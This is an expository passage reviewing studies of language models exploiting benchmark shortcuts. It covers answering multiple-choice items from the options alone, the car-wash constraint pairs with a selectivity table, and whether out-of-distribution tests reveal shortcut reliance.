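In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve language models only the answer options for 1,000 questions from each of three multiple-choice benchmarks. The models chose an answer with and without reasoning first. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a school science test where most questions have four options. The models had no labelled examples in their prompts, whereas Namjoo and colleagues needed labelled answers to train a classifier that did something similar on TruthfulQA.

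Reasoning helped more when the models saw the whole question than when they saw only the options. It raised accuracy in at least 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark with the whole question, and in 15 with only the options. On SuperGPQA, a graduate-level benchmark, three models scored about the same with or without the questions when they did not use reasoning, so their scores on the whole questions may have come largely from the options. With reasoning, they scored clearly higher when they saw the questions.

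The transcripts suggest that the models made some choices for superficial reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could not see the question, had to choose between a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. It picked the engine because the others belong in a kitchen. This was correct, because the question asked what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle, which was wrong.

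More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to reconstruct the missing question. On ARC, the questions they proposed matched the original in meaning in 83% of cases where the model answered correctly and 9% of cases where it did not. Balepur and colleagues conclude that success without the question is not always a flaw, which is fair because working out a question from its answers takes knowledge and skill. However, a model that had seen the benchmark could also reconstruct its questions. None of the proposed questions matched the original word for word, but the researchers do not rule out leakage. The transcripts may also leave out what determined an answer, though they passed three standard checks.

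Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested newer models on cues from everyday life. When someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. A short distance is usually a good reason to walk, so this cue is not a dataset artifact. But the work shows that tests of such reasoning can easily contain an artifact. If every question has a hidden constraint, a model can get a perfect score by always choosing the more cautious option.

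Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a small edit. In one version an unstated constraint applies, and in the other it doesn't, for example because the object to be moved is a lamp instead of a couch. They measured

selectivity = P(cautious option | constraint applies) − P(cautious option | constraint removed).

A model that follows the constraint perfectly scores 1, and one that ignores it scores 0, even if it always picks the cautious option.

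| Model | Cautious option, constraint applies | Cautious option, constraint removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Among the ten models, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on questions where the constraint applied but fourth on selectivity. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher than the human raters, whose score is probably too high because their judgements also determined which questions stayed in the test. The best current models can therefore ignore a misleading everyday cue most of the time. However, the ten models together chose correctly in only 73% of trials where an object had to be present, as at the car wash.

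In a separate experiment on seven open models, researchers varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured each model's relative preference for walking. The preference fell with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, although distance would not have mattered if the models had understood that the car must be there. This constraint only shifted the preference towards driving by a roughly constant amount. Six of the seven models switched to driving at between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

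Telling four models to think step by step changed their selectivity by about 0.01 or less. This is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the models ran with default settings and some already reason before answering. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, ranked second, but GPT-OSS-120B, which also reasons, scored only 0.64.

### Whether other benchmarks reveal shortcuts

Researchers often check for shortcuts by testing a model on another dataset for the same task. This works only if the shortcut fails on that dataset. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) examined this method in question answering, where a model must find the answer to a question in a passage. They measured how much each of several models fine-tuned on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles, relied on five known shortcuts, such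 as choosing a phrase close to the question's words. For each shortcut, they compared accuracy on SQuAD questions where it works and where it doesn't.

They then ranked the models by this measure and by their accuracy on five other datasets. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Accuracy on TriviaQA gave a τ of at least 0.81, so it put about 90% of pairs in the same order as the shortcut measure. Accuracy on Natural Questions gave 0.09, or about 55% of pairs, which is close to chance. Accuracy on SQuAD itself, an ordinary test on familiar data, gave 0.70 and was a much better guide to shortcut use than accuracy on Natural Questions or SearchQA.

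One reason is that the datasets share shortcuts. The researchers trained RoBERTa on each dataset separately and measured its average relative drop in accuracy on SQuAD questions where the shortcuts fail. The drop was about 3% after training on SQuAD, but 15% after training on TriviaQA and 16% after training on SearchQA. Part of the larger drops may reflect the unfamiliar format, since those models had not trained on SQuAD. Still, a model that learned a shortcut from one dataset could use it to score higher on another.

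Štefánik and colleagues studied fine-tuned models, so their results may not apply to language models that answer from a prompt. Shortcuts shared across benchmarks are still a problem for these models, and pooling more benchmarks may not solve it. The average over all five outside datasets gave a τ of 0.76, no better than AdversarialQA alone. A model can therefore average well across many benchmarks while relying on a shortcut that works on most of them. Tests such as HANS or the paired car-wash questions, which are deliberately designed so that the cue suggests the wrong answer, detect such shortcuts more reliably.
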